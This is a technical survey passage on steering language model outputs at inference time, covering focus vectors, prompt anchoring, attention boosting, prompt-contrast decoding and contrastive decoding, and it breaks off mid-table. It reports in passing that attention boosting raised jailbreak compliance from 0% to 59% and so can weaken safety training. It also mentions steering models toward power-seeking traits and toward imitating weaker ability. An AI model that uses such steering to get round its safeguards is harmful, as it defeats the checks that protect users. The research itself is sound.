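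MISVO is still much slower than methods that steer a single pass, because it generates hundreds of complete responses to deliver one. On the smallest model, it took 49 seconds per prompt and used 10.7 GB of memory, while best-of-N took 24 seconds and used 3.7 GB. Entesari and colleagues compared the two methods using the same number of responses rather than the same running time. With equal time, best-of-N could generate about twice as many responses, which might close part of the gap in results.

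## Focus vectors that mark which input should matter

The methods so far control what kind of text the model writes, but sometimes you want to control which part of the input it writes about. Ji and colleagues set up a task in which a user highlights a few sentences of the input, and the model should write something relevant to them. In one of their dialogue examples, the model has to reply to a greeting using a persona made up of four facts, including that it has a dog named Pedro and works in healthcare. The reply should be about the dog or the job, depending on which one the user highlights.

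### Getting highlights from ordinary training data

Datasets of articles and summaries don't record which sentences each summary is about, so Ji and colleagues infer this from a model they have already fine-tuned on the task. For each input x and its known target text y, they replace one sentence S with meaningless padding tokens and measure how far the log-probability of the target falls:

A(S) = log P(y | x) − log P(y | x with S padded out)

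Suppose the target reply is about a lost dog and has a log-probability of −20. If replacing the sentence about Pedro with padding lowers this to −26, that sentence scores 6. If replacing a sentence about muffins lowers it to only −20.3, that sentence scores 0.3. The highest-scoring sentences become the highlights for training. The right number of highlights is unknown, so it is chosen at random, from one to three for dialogue and from two to five for news.

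This technique is called leave-one-out attribution. Ji and colleagues tested it by checking how often its top sentence was one that people had highlighted, which was 62% of the time for dialogue and 64% for news. Ranking sentences by the size of the gradient at their tokens scored 54% and 44%, and ranking them by the decoder's attention weights scored only 29% and 40%. The dialogue inputs have about 11 sentences with one to three highlights each, so random guessing would score between 9% and 27%, and attention weights did little better on dialogue.

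### Training the vectors

Focus vectors change each token's embedding h in one of two ways:

- highlighted tokens: h → h ⊙ s_focus + b_focus
- all other tokens: h → h ⊙ s_other + b_other

The symbol ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. For example, a scale of (1.1, 0.9) and a bias of (0, 0.2) change the embedding (2, −1) to (2.2, −0.7).

Each encoder layer has its own two scales and two biases, as do the input embeddings. With L layers and embeddings of length d, there are 4(L+1)d trainable parameters. BART-base, the model used in the news test, has L = 6 and d = 768, which gives 21,504.

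Training adjusts only the focus vectors, to maximize the likelihood of the target text given the input and the inferred highlights. The frozen model was already trained on the same inputs and targets, so the only new information is which sentences the target is about. The vectors can lower the loss by giving those sentences more influence on the output. At test time, the user's highlights replace the inferred ones.

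The trained vectors changed the embeddings only slightly, with scales close to 1 and biases close to 0. The scales for unhighlighted tokens tended to shrink their embeddings.

### Results on dialogue and news

Ji and colleagues used Blenderbot, a 400-million-parameter chat model, for dialogue from the PersonaChat dataset, and BART-base for news summaries from CNN/Dailymail. They collected about 4,000 human-highlighted examples for each task and kept half for testing. ROUGE-1 measures single-word overlap between the output and a reference text. Perplexity here is the steered model's perplexity on the reference text, so a lower figure means that steering made that text more likely.

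| Method | Dialogue: perplexity | Dialogue: ROUGE-1 | News: perplexity | News: ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 28.73 | 17.02 | 4.51 | 43.48 |
| Pad out everything else | 38.93 | 16.69 | 19.62 | 39.31 |
| Prepend key phrases from the highlights | 23.64 | 17.31 | 4.56 | 43.81 |
| Attention offset | 23.79 | 21.10 | 4.49 | 43.96 |
| Focus vectors | 22.51 | 20.81 | 4.48 | 45.92 |

The attention offset is the most interesting baseline because it needs almost no training. In cross-attention, a softmax turns the match scores between query and keys into attention weights. The baseline adds a constant s to the scores of highlighted tokens. By the odds rule, this multiplies the ratio of a highlighted token's weight to an unhighlighted token's weight by e^s.

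This did slightly better than focus vectors on ROUGE-1 for dialogue, but slightly worse on the other measures. It had almost no effect on news. The best offset was about 3.02 for Blenderbot, which multiplies the relative weight by 20, but only about 0.17 for BART, which multiplies it by 1.19. Larger offsets made BART worse.

Ji and colleagues suggest that this is because BART's encoder has six layers and Blenderbot's has two. Each layer mixes information between tokens, so after six layers the embedding at a highlighted position may no longer mainly represent that token. I'd expect this mixing to hurt focus vectors too if they acted only after the last layer, but that version scored 46.06, as good as the full one. Another possible explanation is that the offset changes only how much attention a token gets, by the same amount throughout the decoder, while focus vectors also change the information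 the token passes on.

The news test probably overstates how well all the methods that use highlights work. Annotators found it too hard to write good summaries, so they read the reference summary first and then marked the sentences it drew on. Real users would highlight before any summary exists. The dialogue test doesn't have this problem, because people chose the highlights before writing the reply.

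Focus vectors also need a training run for each model and task, and they have no setting for strength. They select from what is already in the input, so you can't use them to ask for a formal tone or a positive opinion. The output can also be relevant but inaccurate. When the highlighted fact was that an uncle and aunt had raised the speaker, the steered reply was "I work with my aunt at her law firm," although there was no law firm in the input. The tests covered only two small encoder-decoder models and used automatic scores, with no human ratings of the output.

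### Selective Prompt Anchoring: highlighting through the logits

Tian and Zhang (2025), in *Selective Prompt Anchoring for Code Generation*, get similar control over decoder-only models without training vectors. Their method, SPA, runs the model twice at each step, once on the full text and once with the highlighted part masked, and amplifies the difference between the two sets of logits.

The method is meant to fix a problem called attention dilution. In five code models, the share of attention going to the user's prompt fell as the program got longer. A model asked to count uppercase vowels might start correctly but later leave out the uppercase condition.

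The derivation starts from a function F(ω), the logits the model would produce if the highlighted text had ω times its normal influence. Two of its values are easy to compute. F(1) is the ordinary logits, z, and F(0) is the logits with the highlighted text masked, z_mask. A first-order Taylor expansion around zero gives

F(ω) ≈ F(0) + ω F′(0)

The slope F′(0) is unknown, so they estimate it as F(1) − F(0). Substituting and rearranging gives

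F(ω) ≈ z + (ω − 1)(z − z_mask)

The logit offset is therefore (ω − 1) times the difference between the logit with the highlighted text and the logit with that text masked. Suppose that "AEIOU" has a logit of 2.0 and "aeiou" has 2.3, and that masking "uppercase vowels" lowers the logit of "AEIOU" to 0.4 but doesn't change that of "aeiou". With ω = 1.25, the offset for "AEIOU" is 0.25 × (2.0 − 0.4) = 0.4, which raises its logit to 2.4, above the 2.3 for "aeiou".

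The mathematics is weaker than it looks. The formula is a straight line through two known points, and SPA uses it beyond both of them, where nothing guarantees that the true function is straight. Tian and Zhang consider adding a second-order term, but it requires F(−1), which they can only get from the straight-line formula, and then the term is always zero. So the case for SPA rests on its results. (Apart from masking a span in place, which keeps every other token in its position, the arithmetic is that of a prompt contrast.)

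### How well SPA works

For the headline results, Tian and Zhang ran SPA only on problems where the model's first program had failed the tests, so it could repair failures but never break a correct answer. On HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, this raised the share solved by DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B from 75.6% to 88.5%. When they applied SPA to every problem, the share was 83.2%. Averaged over six models, the gain on HumanEval was 7.4 percentage points with the tests as a filter and 4.7 without it, the relevant figure if you don't have tests.

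The gains were largest on the longest prompts, where dilution should be worst. With SPA on for every problem, scores rose by 1.1 points on the third of HumanEval with the shortest prompts and by 11.7 on the third with the longest. However, the models already solved 74% of the short-prompt problems without SPA and only 31% of the long-prompt ones, so the latter also had more room to improve. Outside programming, a Llama 3.1 8B model gained 3.1 points on truthfulness and 1.1 on school mathematics, but nothing on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is too short for dilution to occur.

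Anchoring only the words that programmers had marked as important improved HumanEval by 3.7 points on average, less than the 5.5 points gained by anchoring the whole natural-language description. Tian and Zhang suggest that the model needs different words at different steps, and that tokens that seem to carry no meaning, such as separators, also matter.

In *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested SPA on other tasks as a baseline for their own method. In CounterFact, the prompt gives a new fact that contradicts what the model learned in training, and the model should answer from the prompt. SPA raised the score of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 39% to 69%. In Bias in Bios, the model has to name a person's occupation, which is in the highlighted opening sentence. SPA lowered accuracy on this task from 76% to 37%, and accuracy fell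 on all five models they tested. SPA also took 5.87 seconds per sample, compared with 0.55 without steering. A second run of the model should only about double the time, so much of the slowdown is probably due to the implementation.

The simplest baseline was to put double asterisks around the highlighted text. This raised the same Qwen3 model to 56% on CounterFact and 81% on Bias in Bios. It didn't help everywhere, but it only requires editing the prompt, so it is worth trying before any of the methods in this section.

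### Adding to attention scores

The attention offset has also been used in decoder-only models, usually to make them follow instructions. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025) introduces InstABoost, which adds a constant B to the attention scores of all instruction tokens. It does this in every layer and in every head, which is one of several attention calculations that a layer runs in parallel. If the instruction gets 5% of a head's attention and B is large enough to multiply its relative weight by 10, its share rises to about 34%.

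They tuned the multiplier e^B between 1 and 20 on Llama 3 8B and compared the results with simply giving the instruction. Success rose from 69% to 88% on tasks that asked for an emotional tone and from 86% to 93% on adopting an AI persona. It didn't change on question answering and fell slightly, from 64% to 62%, on avoiding toxicity. On jailbreak tasks, where success means getting the model to comply with requests it normally refuses, it rose from 0% to 59%. Attention boosting can therefore weaken safety training as well as strengthen a safety instruction. (Adding a random vector to the activations reached 83% on those tasks, so they may not be a good test of precise steering.)

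Too much attention to the instruction leaves too little for the question. Guardieiro and colleagues show this with SpotLight, an earlier method that guarantees the instruction a minimum share of attention. They told a model to sound sad and asked it, "How do you define art?" With a minimum of 20%, the model gave a sad answer about art. At 40%, it wrote only about feeling sad. InstABoost stayed on topic even with a multiplier of 19, although its fluency score dropped.

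*The Safety Operator* (2026) raises a different objection, that these methods are built only to amplify and so can't tone down a safety instruction that makes a model refuse harmless requests. But the arithmetic allows a negative B, and *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) considers boosting one instruction while suppressing a conflicting one. In its example of a model disobeying a system instruction, attention in the later layers concentrated on the user's conflicting text.

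Changing attention scores directly also means giving up the speed of software such as FlashAttention, which never stores the full table of attention weights. Li, Niu and colleagues avoid this by editing the keys of highlighted tokens before the model computes attention. They find the directions in which a token's key moves when a question makes that token relevant, then stretch the key along those directions. On the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the method scored 99% on CounterFact and 89% on Bias in Bios, and added only 0.03 seconds per sample.

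*PRISM-Δ* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) edits the values as well as the keys, so a highlighted token gets more attention and also passes on different information. Focus vectors also change both keys and values, since the decoder computes them from the same altered embeddings. In these newer models, though, editing the values added little accuracy, and on CounterFact, editing only the keys did better than editing both on all five models.

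### When steering moves attention by accident

Steering for another purpose can also draw attention away from the input that matters. In *Don't Lose Focus*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) study steering vectors that act on attention queries. Adding a steering vector r with strength λ to a query changes its score with key k_j by λ(r · k_j)/√d, where d is the key's dimension. Some tokens gain attention at the expense of others because this change differs between keys, whereas an equal change for every key would cancel in the softmax.

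Steering often takes attention away from tokens the model needs. In prompts averaging 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens received 80% of a head's attention, and steering frequently moved attention from these to other tokens. One steered model's output incorrectly stated that a word problem didn't give the price of a pizza.

Blocking every shift in attention also removes most of the steering, so SKOP, a method from Luo and colleagues, removes only the parts of the steering vector that move attention from important tokens to unimportant ones, and only in the 20% of attention heads most prone to this. When they steered Llama 3.1 8B toward power-seeking and other traits, its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 75% to 23% with ordinary query steering, but only to 67% with SKOP, which kept over 95% of the steering effect. In a separate test, they steered the model to put its answers in quotation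 marks while it looked up a fact in a 16,000-token text. It found the fact 98% of the time without steering, 73% with ordinary query steering and 88% with SKOP.

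## Contrasting two prompts given to the same model

Selective Prompt Anchoring measures how much a highlighted span matters by masking it and comparing the logits. You can make the same comparison with any two prompts. Add a sentence about the reader, a document or a new system prompt, see how the logits change, and then make that change larger or smaller. At each step, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on the prompt with the added text, followed by the output so far, to get the logits z_with.
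2. Run the same model on the prompt without the added text, followed by the same output, to get z_without.
3. Compute z = z_with + λ(z_with − z_without).
4. Pick a token from the softmax of z and add it to both sequences.

Both sequences need the same token in step 4. If each run continued with its own choice, the two texts would diverge, and the difference in logits would no longer measure the effect of the added text.

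At λ = 0 the formula reduces to ordinary prompting with the added text, and at λ = −1 it reduces to prompting without it. Positive values strengthen the effect of the added text, values between −1 and 0 weaken it, and values below −1 push the output away from the added text.

Suppose the prompt asks for an explanation of Newton's second law and the added text is "I am a toddler". The word "push" has a logit of 2.0 with the added text and 0.5 without it, while "force" has 2.5 and 3.0. The added text multiplies the odds of "push" against "force" by e², or about 7.4, and each further unit of λ multiplies them by 7.4 again:

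| λ | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of "push" against "force" | 0.011 | 0.082 | 0.61 | 4.5 | 245 |

### One formula, several scales

Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, took the method from image generation. Their target is p(text) × p(prompt | text)^γ, the Bayes split with a strength on the classifier's term. A separate classifier could supply p(prompt | text), but by Bayes' rule this term is proportional to p(text | prompt)/p(text), and a language model can compute both of those itself. This is why the method is "classifier-free". For each token, the score is

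log p(token) + γ[log p(token | prompt) − log p(token)]

This formula starts from the run without the prompt, so γ = 1 is ordinary prompting and γ = 1 + λ.

Other papers contrast different pairs of prompts. Context-aware decoding (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023, *Trusting Your Evidence*) compares a question with and without a document. *PREADD* (Pei, Yang and Klein, 2023) compares a prompt with and without a prefix that describes an attribute, and Context Steering (He and colleagues) compares a prompt with and without personal details about the user. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a custom system prompt with the default one, and *PromptCD* (Bi, Ge and colleagues, 2026) contrasts an instruction to behave in some way with an instruction to do the reverse.

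| Method | Setting in the paper | Equivalent λ |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier-free guidance | γ | γ − 1 |
| Context-aware decoding | α | α |
| PREADD | α | α − 1 |
| Context Steering | λ | λ |
| System prompt strength (Dong and colleagues) | α | α |
| PromptCD | γ | γ/(1 − γ), for γ below 1 |

Unlike the other methods, PromptCD uses the score log P⁺ − γ log P⁻, where P⁺ and P⁻ are the probabilities under the positive and negative prompts. Dividing this score by 1 − γ gives the standard formula. The default γ of 0.5 is therefore equivalent to λ = 1 with all the scores halved, which has the same effect as sampling at temperature 2.

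### Classifier-free guidance: giving the whole prompt more weight

Sanchez and colleagues tested 15 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA families on nine benchmarks at λ = 0.5. Most scores rose, with the largest gains on LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage. LLaMA-7B's score on it rose from 73.6% to 81.3%. But for unknown reasons, all 15 models did worse on WinoGrande, which tests working out what a pronoun refers to, and the LLaMA models did slightly worse on two question-answering benchmarks.

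Guidance also makes the output less varied. A 350-million-parameter model solved 11.0% of HumanEval's Python problems on the first attempt without guidance, 11.8% at λ = 0.1 and 8.6% at λ = 1. With 100 attempts per problem, even λ = 0.1 lowered the share solved from 22.0% to 20.1%, as the model no longer solved some problems it had occasionally solved by luck.

For chatbots, Sanchez and colleagues replaced the empty second prompt with the default system prompt. If the default asks for "an appropriate response" and the edited version asks for "a sad response", the effect of the shared wording mostly cancels and the contrast amplifies the sadness. They generated answers to 1,740 combinations of system prompt and question with a small open model, GPT4All, and collected 611 votes from 71 people. At λ = 2, 75% of votes favored the steered answer for following the system prompt, and the answers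 stayed as relevant to the question as before. Relevance began to fall at λ = 3. The votes were spread over six values of λ, so the 75% figure is probably based on only about a hundred votes.

### Context-aware decoding: documents that contradict the model's memory

A language model sometimes gives the answer it learned in training even when the prompt contains a newer one. Shi and colleagues describe a LLaMA model that read a document listing Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022 and still answered that the country had won two. Subtracting the logits the model computes without the document reduces the influence of the remembered answer.

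They tested this on NQ-Swap, a set of questions paired with documents in which a random name replaces the true answer. At λ = 1, the share of questions for which LLaMA-30B gave the document's answer rose from 9.6% to 37.7%. With the original documents, it rose from 23.8% to 34.0%. For news summaries they used λ = 0.5, and an automatic score for factual consistency rose from 76.8 to 87.8.

The gains were smaller for FLAN-T5, an instruction-tuned model that already used the documents well. The 11-billion-parameter version gained four points on the altered documents and lost three on the originals. Shi and colleagues attributed the loss to FLAN-T5 having trained on the original dataset, but later work suggests the problem is more general. In *Two Views, Two Strengths*, Lee, Park and Lim (2026) retested the method on six newer instruction-tuned models. At λ = 1, scores rose by 7.8 points on passages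 that contradict the model's memory and fell by 2.1 on ordinary ones. At λ = 2, the loss on ordinary passages grew to 7.7 points.

The odds rule suggests how a helpful passage can lead to a wrong answer. Suppose the right answer is already likely without the passage, with a probability of 0.6, and rises to 0.8 with it. Another name in the passage rises from 0.005 to 0.1. At λ = 1, before rescaling, the contrast multiplies the right answer's 0.8 by 1.33, giving 1.07, and the other name's 0.1 by 20, giving 2. The wrong name comes out ahead because the contrast boosts an answer more when the passage raised its probability by a larger factor, and an answer that was already likely has little room to rise.

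Lee and colleagues noticed that dropping the passage also means dropping the instruction to answer from it. They measured the two effects separately by swapping in an unrelated passage or reversing the instruction. Changing the passage lowered the log-probability of the model's output by a median of 22 times as much as changing the instruction. But the instruction's effect was more selective. It was 59% smaller on ordinary passages than on contradictory ones, while the passage's effect was 31% smaller.

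You can therefore amplify the instruction strongly with little effect on ordinary answers. The method runs the model three times per token and adds both differences, with a strength of 1.0 for the instruction and 0.5 for the passage. It gained 7.2 points on contradictory passages and 0.8 on ordinary ones.

### Context Steering: a dial for personalization

He and colleagues use the standard formula, but the equation they give for the probability of a complete text X doesn't match it. It reads

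P(X) ∝ P(X | no context) × [P(X | context)/P(X | no context)]^λ

Rearranging the logit formula gives an exponent of 1 + λ. You can check this by setting λ to 0, which should give ordinary prompting, but the printed equation gives the probability without context. The printed exponent does fit the paper's version for several contexts, which starts from the logits without context. If you implement the printed form, λ = 1 gives ordinary prompting, and you get one unit less steering than you asked for.

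Their main evidence is a study of film descriptions by Llama-2-7B-chat. Each request paired a film with a genre the user liked, usually a poor match, such as *Blade Runner 2049* for a fan of comedies. They generated 70 responses, one for each of 14 pairs at each of five strengths from −1 to 3. Fifteen people rated how personalized each response was on a five-point scale, without knowing the strength. The rank correlation between strength and rating was 0.67.

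Some of that correlation must come from the responses at λ = −1, which didn't use the genre. The raters also judged only personalization, not usefulness. For example, at λ = 0, the model wrote that a comedy fan might not find the film very funny. At λ = 3, it described the humour of the film's androids and the comic relief in Jared Leto's performance, which is more personalized but arguably worse advice.

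In an automatic comparison judged by GPT-4, repeatedly asking the model to make its answer more personal also worked reliably, but each request required more computation. Showing the model one example of a personalized answer was less reliable and sometimes made the output less personal.

To test whether steering reduces accuracy, He and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B multiple-choice science questions along with an irrelevant context, a false one ("Math is not real") or a long passage from a novel. Accuracy fell by at most 4.6% at λ = 3. The loss could be larger in free-form answers like the film descriptions, where a model has more opportunity to invent things.

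Amplifying a personal detail can also amplify the stereotypes the model associates with it. When the context was "I am a black person interested in science", the explanation of Newton's second law at λ = 3 used the example of a police officer trying to stop the user. The responses at λ = −1 and 0 were ordinary.

At strengths of about 4 and above, the text often breaks down into run-together words and fragments of other languages. He and colleagues call this a numerical issue, but rounding errors are probably not the main cause. Suppose a nonsense token has a probability of one in a million with the context and one in a billion without it. At λ = 4, the contrast multiplies its probability by 1,000⁴, or a trillion, which makes it more likely than any sensible token. Very small probabilities are noisy, and in a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, a few will have ratios this extreme.

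### Negative strengths push away but don't reverse

Subtracting "I am weak in STEM" may not give the same result as adding "I am proficient in STEM". When He et al. subtracted the first prompt at λ = −3, the model gave a standard textbook explanation of Newton's law, with no sign that the reader was an expert. They suggest this is because a sentence has many opposites. Someone who isn't weak in STEM could be average at it, or good at art instead, and subtracting the sentence doesn't specify which.

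Negative strengths are more useful when you only want less of something. Pei and colleagues write a prefix that describes the unwanted attribute and set λ to −2 (their α = −1), which squares each token's ordinary probability and divides the result by the token's probability with the prefix. This way, they don't have to tell the model what not to do. They tested a 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model without instruction tuning, measuring gender bias as the distance between the probability of a female pronoun and 0.5, averaged over 40 occupations. The bias was 0.201 without steering. It rose to 0.254 with a prefix stating that the text had no gender stereotypes, and fell to 0.157 when they steered away from a prefix stating that the text had them.

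The results for each occupation make this less impressive. Steering raised the probability of a female pronoun for 33 of the 40 occupations. The model already favoured female pronouns for ten of the 40, including nurse and hairdresser, and steering raised the probability further for eight of those ten. For "salesperson", the probability rose from 0.476, which is almost balanced, to 0.681. Steering away from a prompt about stereotypes therefore doesn't guarantee a balanced output, and much of the improvement seems to come from a general shift toward female pronouns in a model that mostly used male ones.

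PREADD can also steer toward a prefix. At λ = 1, Pei and colleagues had the model continue positive film reviews in a negative tone. It succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 31% with the prefix alone and 53% with FUDGE. Perplexity rose from 51 to 68, and the continuations were less similar in content to their openings. Setting α beyond about 2.5 in either direction tended to produce nonsense, mostly when steering toward a prefix.

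### Inferring the strength from a text

Context Steering can also run in reverse, to estimate how strongly an existing text reflects a context. You choose candidate values of λ, compute the probability of the text at each one, and divide each probability by their sum. If all the candidates were equally likely beforehand, the results are the probabilities of each λ given the text.

If "push" and "force" from the earlier example are the only two options, the probability of "push" is 0.08 at λ = −1, 0.38 at λ = 0 and 0.82 at λ = 1. When a text contains "push", dividing each of these by their total, 1.27, gives the three strengths probabilities of 0.06, 0.30 and 0.64, so the text was probably written for a small child. If the text contains "push" and "force" once each in similar places, the probabilities are 0.15, 0.52 and 0.33, and ordinary prompting (λ = 0) becomes the best guess.

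For this purpose, He and colleagues recommend contrasting two opposite contexts instead of comparing one context with no context. "I am of low STEM proficiency" makes every scientific word more likely, so any text about science would seem to reflect low proficiency. Subtracting the logits for "I am of high STEM proficiency" cancels the effect of the shared topic.

Another experiment used the same idea to match hateful tweets to the claims they imply, such as that immigrants are taking over or that they are inferior. The method picks the claim under which the tweet is most probable. For tweets about Black people, it was right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for a language model asked directly and 88% for people. The corresponding figures were 47%, 37% and 64% for tweets about immigrants, and 60.5%, 62% and 63% for tweets about Muslims. Tweets about Black people and Muslims had only two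 claims to choose from, so guessing would be right half the time.

The estimates can be wrong when a text is unlike anything the model would write under either context. Explanations written for "a toddler" were estimated to be less beginner-like than those written for a beginner, because their chatty style was far from both contexts.

### System prompt strength: overriding the helpful assistant

Chat models have trouble with roles that conflict with being a capable, helpful assistant. Dong and colleagues contrasted the system prompt for such a role with a default like "You are a helpful assistant". They tested three Qwen2.5 models (7B, 14B and 32B), Llama 3.1 8B and a 32B Olmo model. The baseline used the same system prompt with λ = 0, and steering took about twice as much computation as the baseline.

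On IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions such as length limits, Llama improved the most. Its strict accuracy rose 8.5 points at λ = 1, from 71.8% to 80.3%. The other four models gained between 1.1 and 2.5 points, so the average gain across all five is about 3.1 points, although the paper reports 5.2. At λ = 2, four of the five models did worse than without steering.

Steering made the wording of the prompt matter less. Across five phrasings of the same instructions, the smallest Qwen model scored between 57% and 64% without steering and between 65% and 69% with it. The main test used the phrasing that worked best without steering, so steering might help more with a less polished prompt.

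The other headline result is a gain of 45 points in refusing off-topic requests. In this test, the system prompt restricts the model to one subject, such as medicine, and the model should answer questions on that subject and refuse others. Dong and colleagues also disguised some of the off-topic questions to make them harder to recognize. Besides the default prompt, they tried subtracting an explicit negative prompt, which describes an overly helpful assistant that answers everything. Llama's results were:

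| Prompt subtracted | λ | Answers on-topic questions | Refuses off-topic questions | Refuses disguised off-topic questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 98.9% | 17.9% | 1.4% |
| Default | 1 | 72.5% | 60.6% | 15.4% |
| Default | 2 | 43.9% | 80.7% | 30.4% |
| Explicit negative | 1 | 98.2% | 44.1% | 3.1% |
| Explicit negative | 3 | 96.2% | 62.8% | 4.8% |

The paper's discussion states that models kept answering on-topic questions when they contrasted with the default prompt, but at λ = 2 Llama refused more than half of the questions it should have answered. The 45-point gain corresponds to the explicit negative prompt at λ = 3, which barely reduced on-topic answers but also barely helped with disguised questions. Only Llama gained this much. With the same settings, the changes for the other four models ranged from a loss of 12 points to a gain of 17.

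Stronger steering also helped models imitate someone with less ability. Qwen2.5-14B still got 91% of school problems right when asked to imitate a student who was weak at maths, but only 11% at λ = 2. Its accuracy when imitating a strong student also fell, from 92.5% to 75.5%, so some of the weak student's drop is probably due to general damage rather than better imitation. Dong and colleagues recommend starting with λ between 0.5 and 1 and going higher only for roles that conflict with the model's training.

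### PromptCD: opposite instructions with a safeguard

Bi and colleagues studied why a clear instruction sometimes fails. In one test, they told Llama-2-7B-chat that the official language of France is English, then asked about the official language of a Frenchman's country. This statement lowered the logit of "French" from 19.3 to 17.6 and raised that of "English" from 12.2 to 17.1. "French" was still slightly ahead, so greedy decoding chose it. Contrasting the runs with and without the statement at a λ of just 0.1 would have put "English" first.

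PromptCD uses an explicit negative prompt, such as an instruction to answer from memory. It also applies a plausibility mask to remove the nonsense tokens that become likely at high strengths. The mask discards any token whose probability under the positive prompt is below a set fraction of the most probable token's. As a rough check that the output made sense, Bi and colleagues measured how often it contained either the remembered answer or the document's answer. For Mistral 7B, this was 92% with both ordinary decoding and PromptCD, but 50% when PromptCD was used without the mask. For Llama-2-7B, removing the mask lowered it from 78% to 31%, even at a strength equivalent to only λ = 1.

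With PromptCD, Mistral 7B gave the document's answer 86% of the time when the document contradicted its memory, compared with 46% for a plain prompt and 73% for the best prompt-only baseline. The advantage over prompting varied a lot. On the same questions, Llama 3 8B scored 73% with PromptCD and 74% with a prompt-only baseline, though PromptCD was much better at keeping the remembered answer out of the response.

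The largest gains were in resisting prompts designed to get harmful answers, where Llama 3 8B's success rate rose from 12% to 95%. The comparison included unsteered models and two fine-tuning methods, but not the positive safety prompt on its own, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from the contrast rather than from asking the model to be safe.

### Weak, long and multiple contexts

A contrast can only amplify a response the model already has. Shi and colleagues point out that if a document doesn't change the model's predictions, the difference is zero and the contrast has no effect at any strength. If the model misunderstands a prompt, a higher strength amplifies the misunderstanding.

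You can check for this before steering by ranking the vocabulary by the difference in log-probability. Sanchez and colleagues did this for the prompt "The dragon flew over Paris, France". Words about dragons, flight and cathedrals ranked near the top at many steps, while "Queensland" and "1913" ranked near the bottom. If the top words have little to do with what you want, rewriting the prompt is likely to help more than raising λ.

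Long contexts are hard to use because the contrast amplifies everything in them, relevant or not. When much of the context is irrelevant, reducing its influence can work better than increasing it. He et al. gave a model a user's past tweets, 24 of them in one example, and had it rewrite a new tweet in the same style. Word overlap with the user's real tweet was 0.40 without the old tweets, 0.39 with them in the prompt, and 0.36 at λ = 0.2, which amplifies their influence. The best score was 0.42 at λ = −0.5, which halves their influence.

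To combine several contexts, He and colleagues start from the logits without any context and add the difference each context makes, multiplied by its own strength. A strength of 1 is the ordinary effect of that context. Equal strengths don't give contexts equal influence. When they asked for a place to visit in Tokyo with "I am hungry" and "I am feeling adventurous" both at 1, the model recommended restaurants and mostly ignored the second context. Conflicting contexts gave worse results. With one context about spending evenings with family and another about staying late at work, both at 2, the model praised the user for wanting "to endure families critical projects".

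## Contrasting a stronger and a weaker pretrained model

Contrastive decoding compares two models instead of two prompts. It favours tokens to which a large model, the expert, gives a higher probability than a small model, the amateur, does. Neither model needs extra training. The method aims to improve the expert's writing in general by moving it away from the mistakes that small models make, whereas most of the methods so far steer toward a chosen attribute, such as politeness.

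### Why subtract a smaller model's predictions

Greedy decoding tends to produce repetitive text because language models assign it high probability. On Wikipedia passages, Li and colleagues found that repetitive text had an average log-probability of −0.79 per token, compared with −3.20 for text written by people. This fault is worse in small models than in large ones, so subtracting a small model's log-probabilities removes much of the advantage of repetitive text. After the subtraction, the human text scored higher, averaging 0.62 per token against 0.21 for the repetitive text.

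The score for a complete continuation is

log p_expert(continuation | prompt) − log p_amateur(continuation | prompt)

Each term is a sum over tokens, so the score for a single token is the log of the ratio p_expert/p_amateur. In one example, the text had already mentioned Hawaii and Honolulu, and the expert tended to repeat them. It gave the correct continuation, "1961", a probability of only 0.1, but "1961" had a much higher ratio than either place name.

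### The plausibility mask

As with prompt contrasts at high strengths, the ratio can favour a very improbable token. Suppose the two models give these probabilities to three tokens:

| Token | Expert | Amateur | Ratio | Log of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.75 | −0.29 |
| B | 0.399 | 0.19999 | 2.0 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 100 | 4.61 |

C wins easily, although the expert gives it a chance of one in a thousand. Li and colleagues prevent this with the plausibility mask that PromptCD also uses. It keeps a token x only if

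p_expert(x) ≥ α × max_w p_expert(w)

They set α to 0.1. Here α sets the cutoff as a fraction of the highest expert probability, and is not a steering strength. The highest expert probability in the table is 0.60, so the cutoff is 0.06. The mask removes C because its expert probability is below the cutoff, and B has the highest remaining score.

The mask also fixes the opposite problem, in which both models are right. The tokenizer splits "unicorn" into "unic" and "orn", and after "unic" both models give "orn" a probability of about 0.99. The log of the ratio is almost zero, so many bad continuations score higher. The mask removes them, because when the expert gives one token a probability above about 0.91, no other token can reach a tenth of that. The top token is then the only candidate, and the amateur has no influence on the choice.

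Removing the mask made the text much worse. Its MAUVE score, which measures how closely a set of generated texts resembles human writing on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.92 to 0.01, and its perplexity rose from 18 to about 200,000.

### Choosing the amateur

Li and colleagues use the smallest model in the expert's family as the amateur, such as OPT-125M for OPT-13B. When they paired GPT-2 models of different sizes, the text improved as the size gap grew. Using the same model as both expert and amateur gave very repetitive text, since there was no difference to exploit. But an amateur can also be too weak. Using a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two, lowered MAUVE to 0.73 because its mistakes are too crude to resemble the expert's.

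You can also change the amateur's temperature. A low temperature increases the penalty on its most probable tokens. A very high one makes the distribution almost uniform, so subtracting it has almost no effect and the repetition returns. Values between 0.5 and 1.5 worked well.

The third choice is how much of the prompt the amateur receives. Li and colleagues gave it only the last token of the prompt, along with the output so far. This adds a kind of prompt contrast, because tokens that depend on the rest of the prompt get a higher ratio of expert to amateur probability. The restriction made little difference. Annotators preferred this version for coherence 42% of the time and the full-prompt version 40% of the time.

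### Tests on open-ended writing

Li and colleagues took the first 32 words of news articles, Wikipedia articles and stories, and had the models continue each for 256 tokens. They used beam search, which keeps several partial texts (here five) and extends the ones with the best scores. Diversity measures how rarely the text repeats phrases, and coherence measures how similar the continuation is to the prompt. For OPT-13B on Wikipedia, the results were:

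| Method | Diversity | MAUVE | Coherence |
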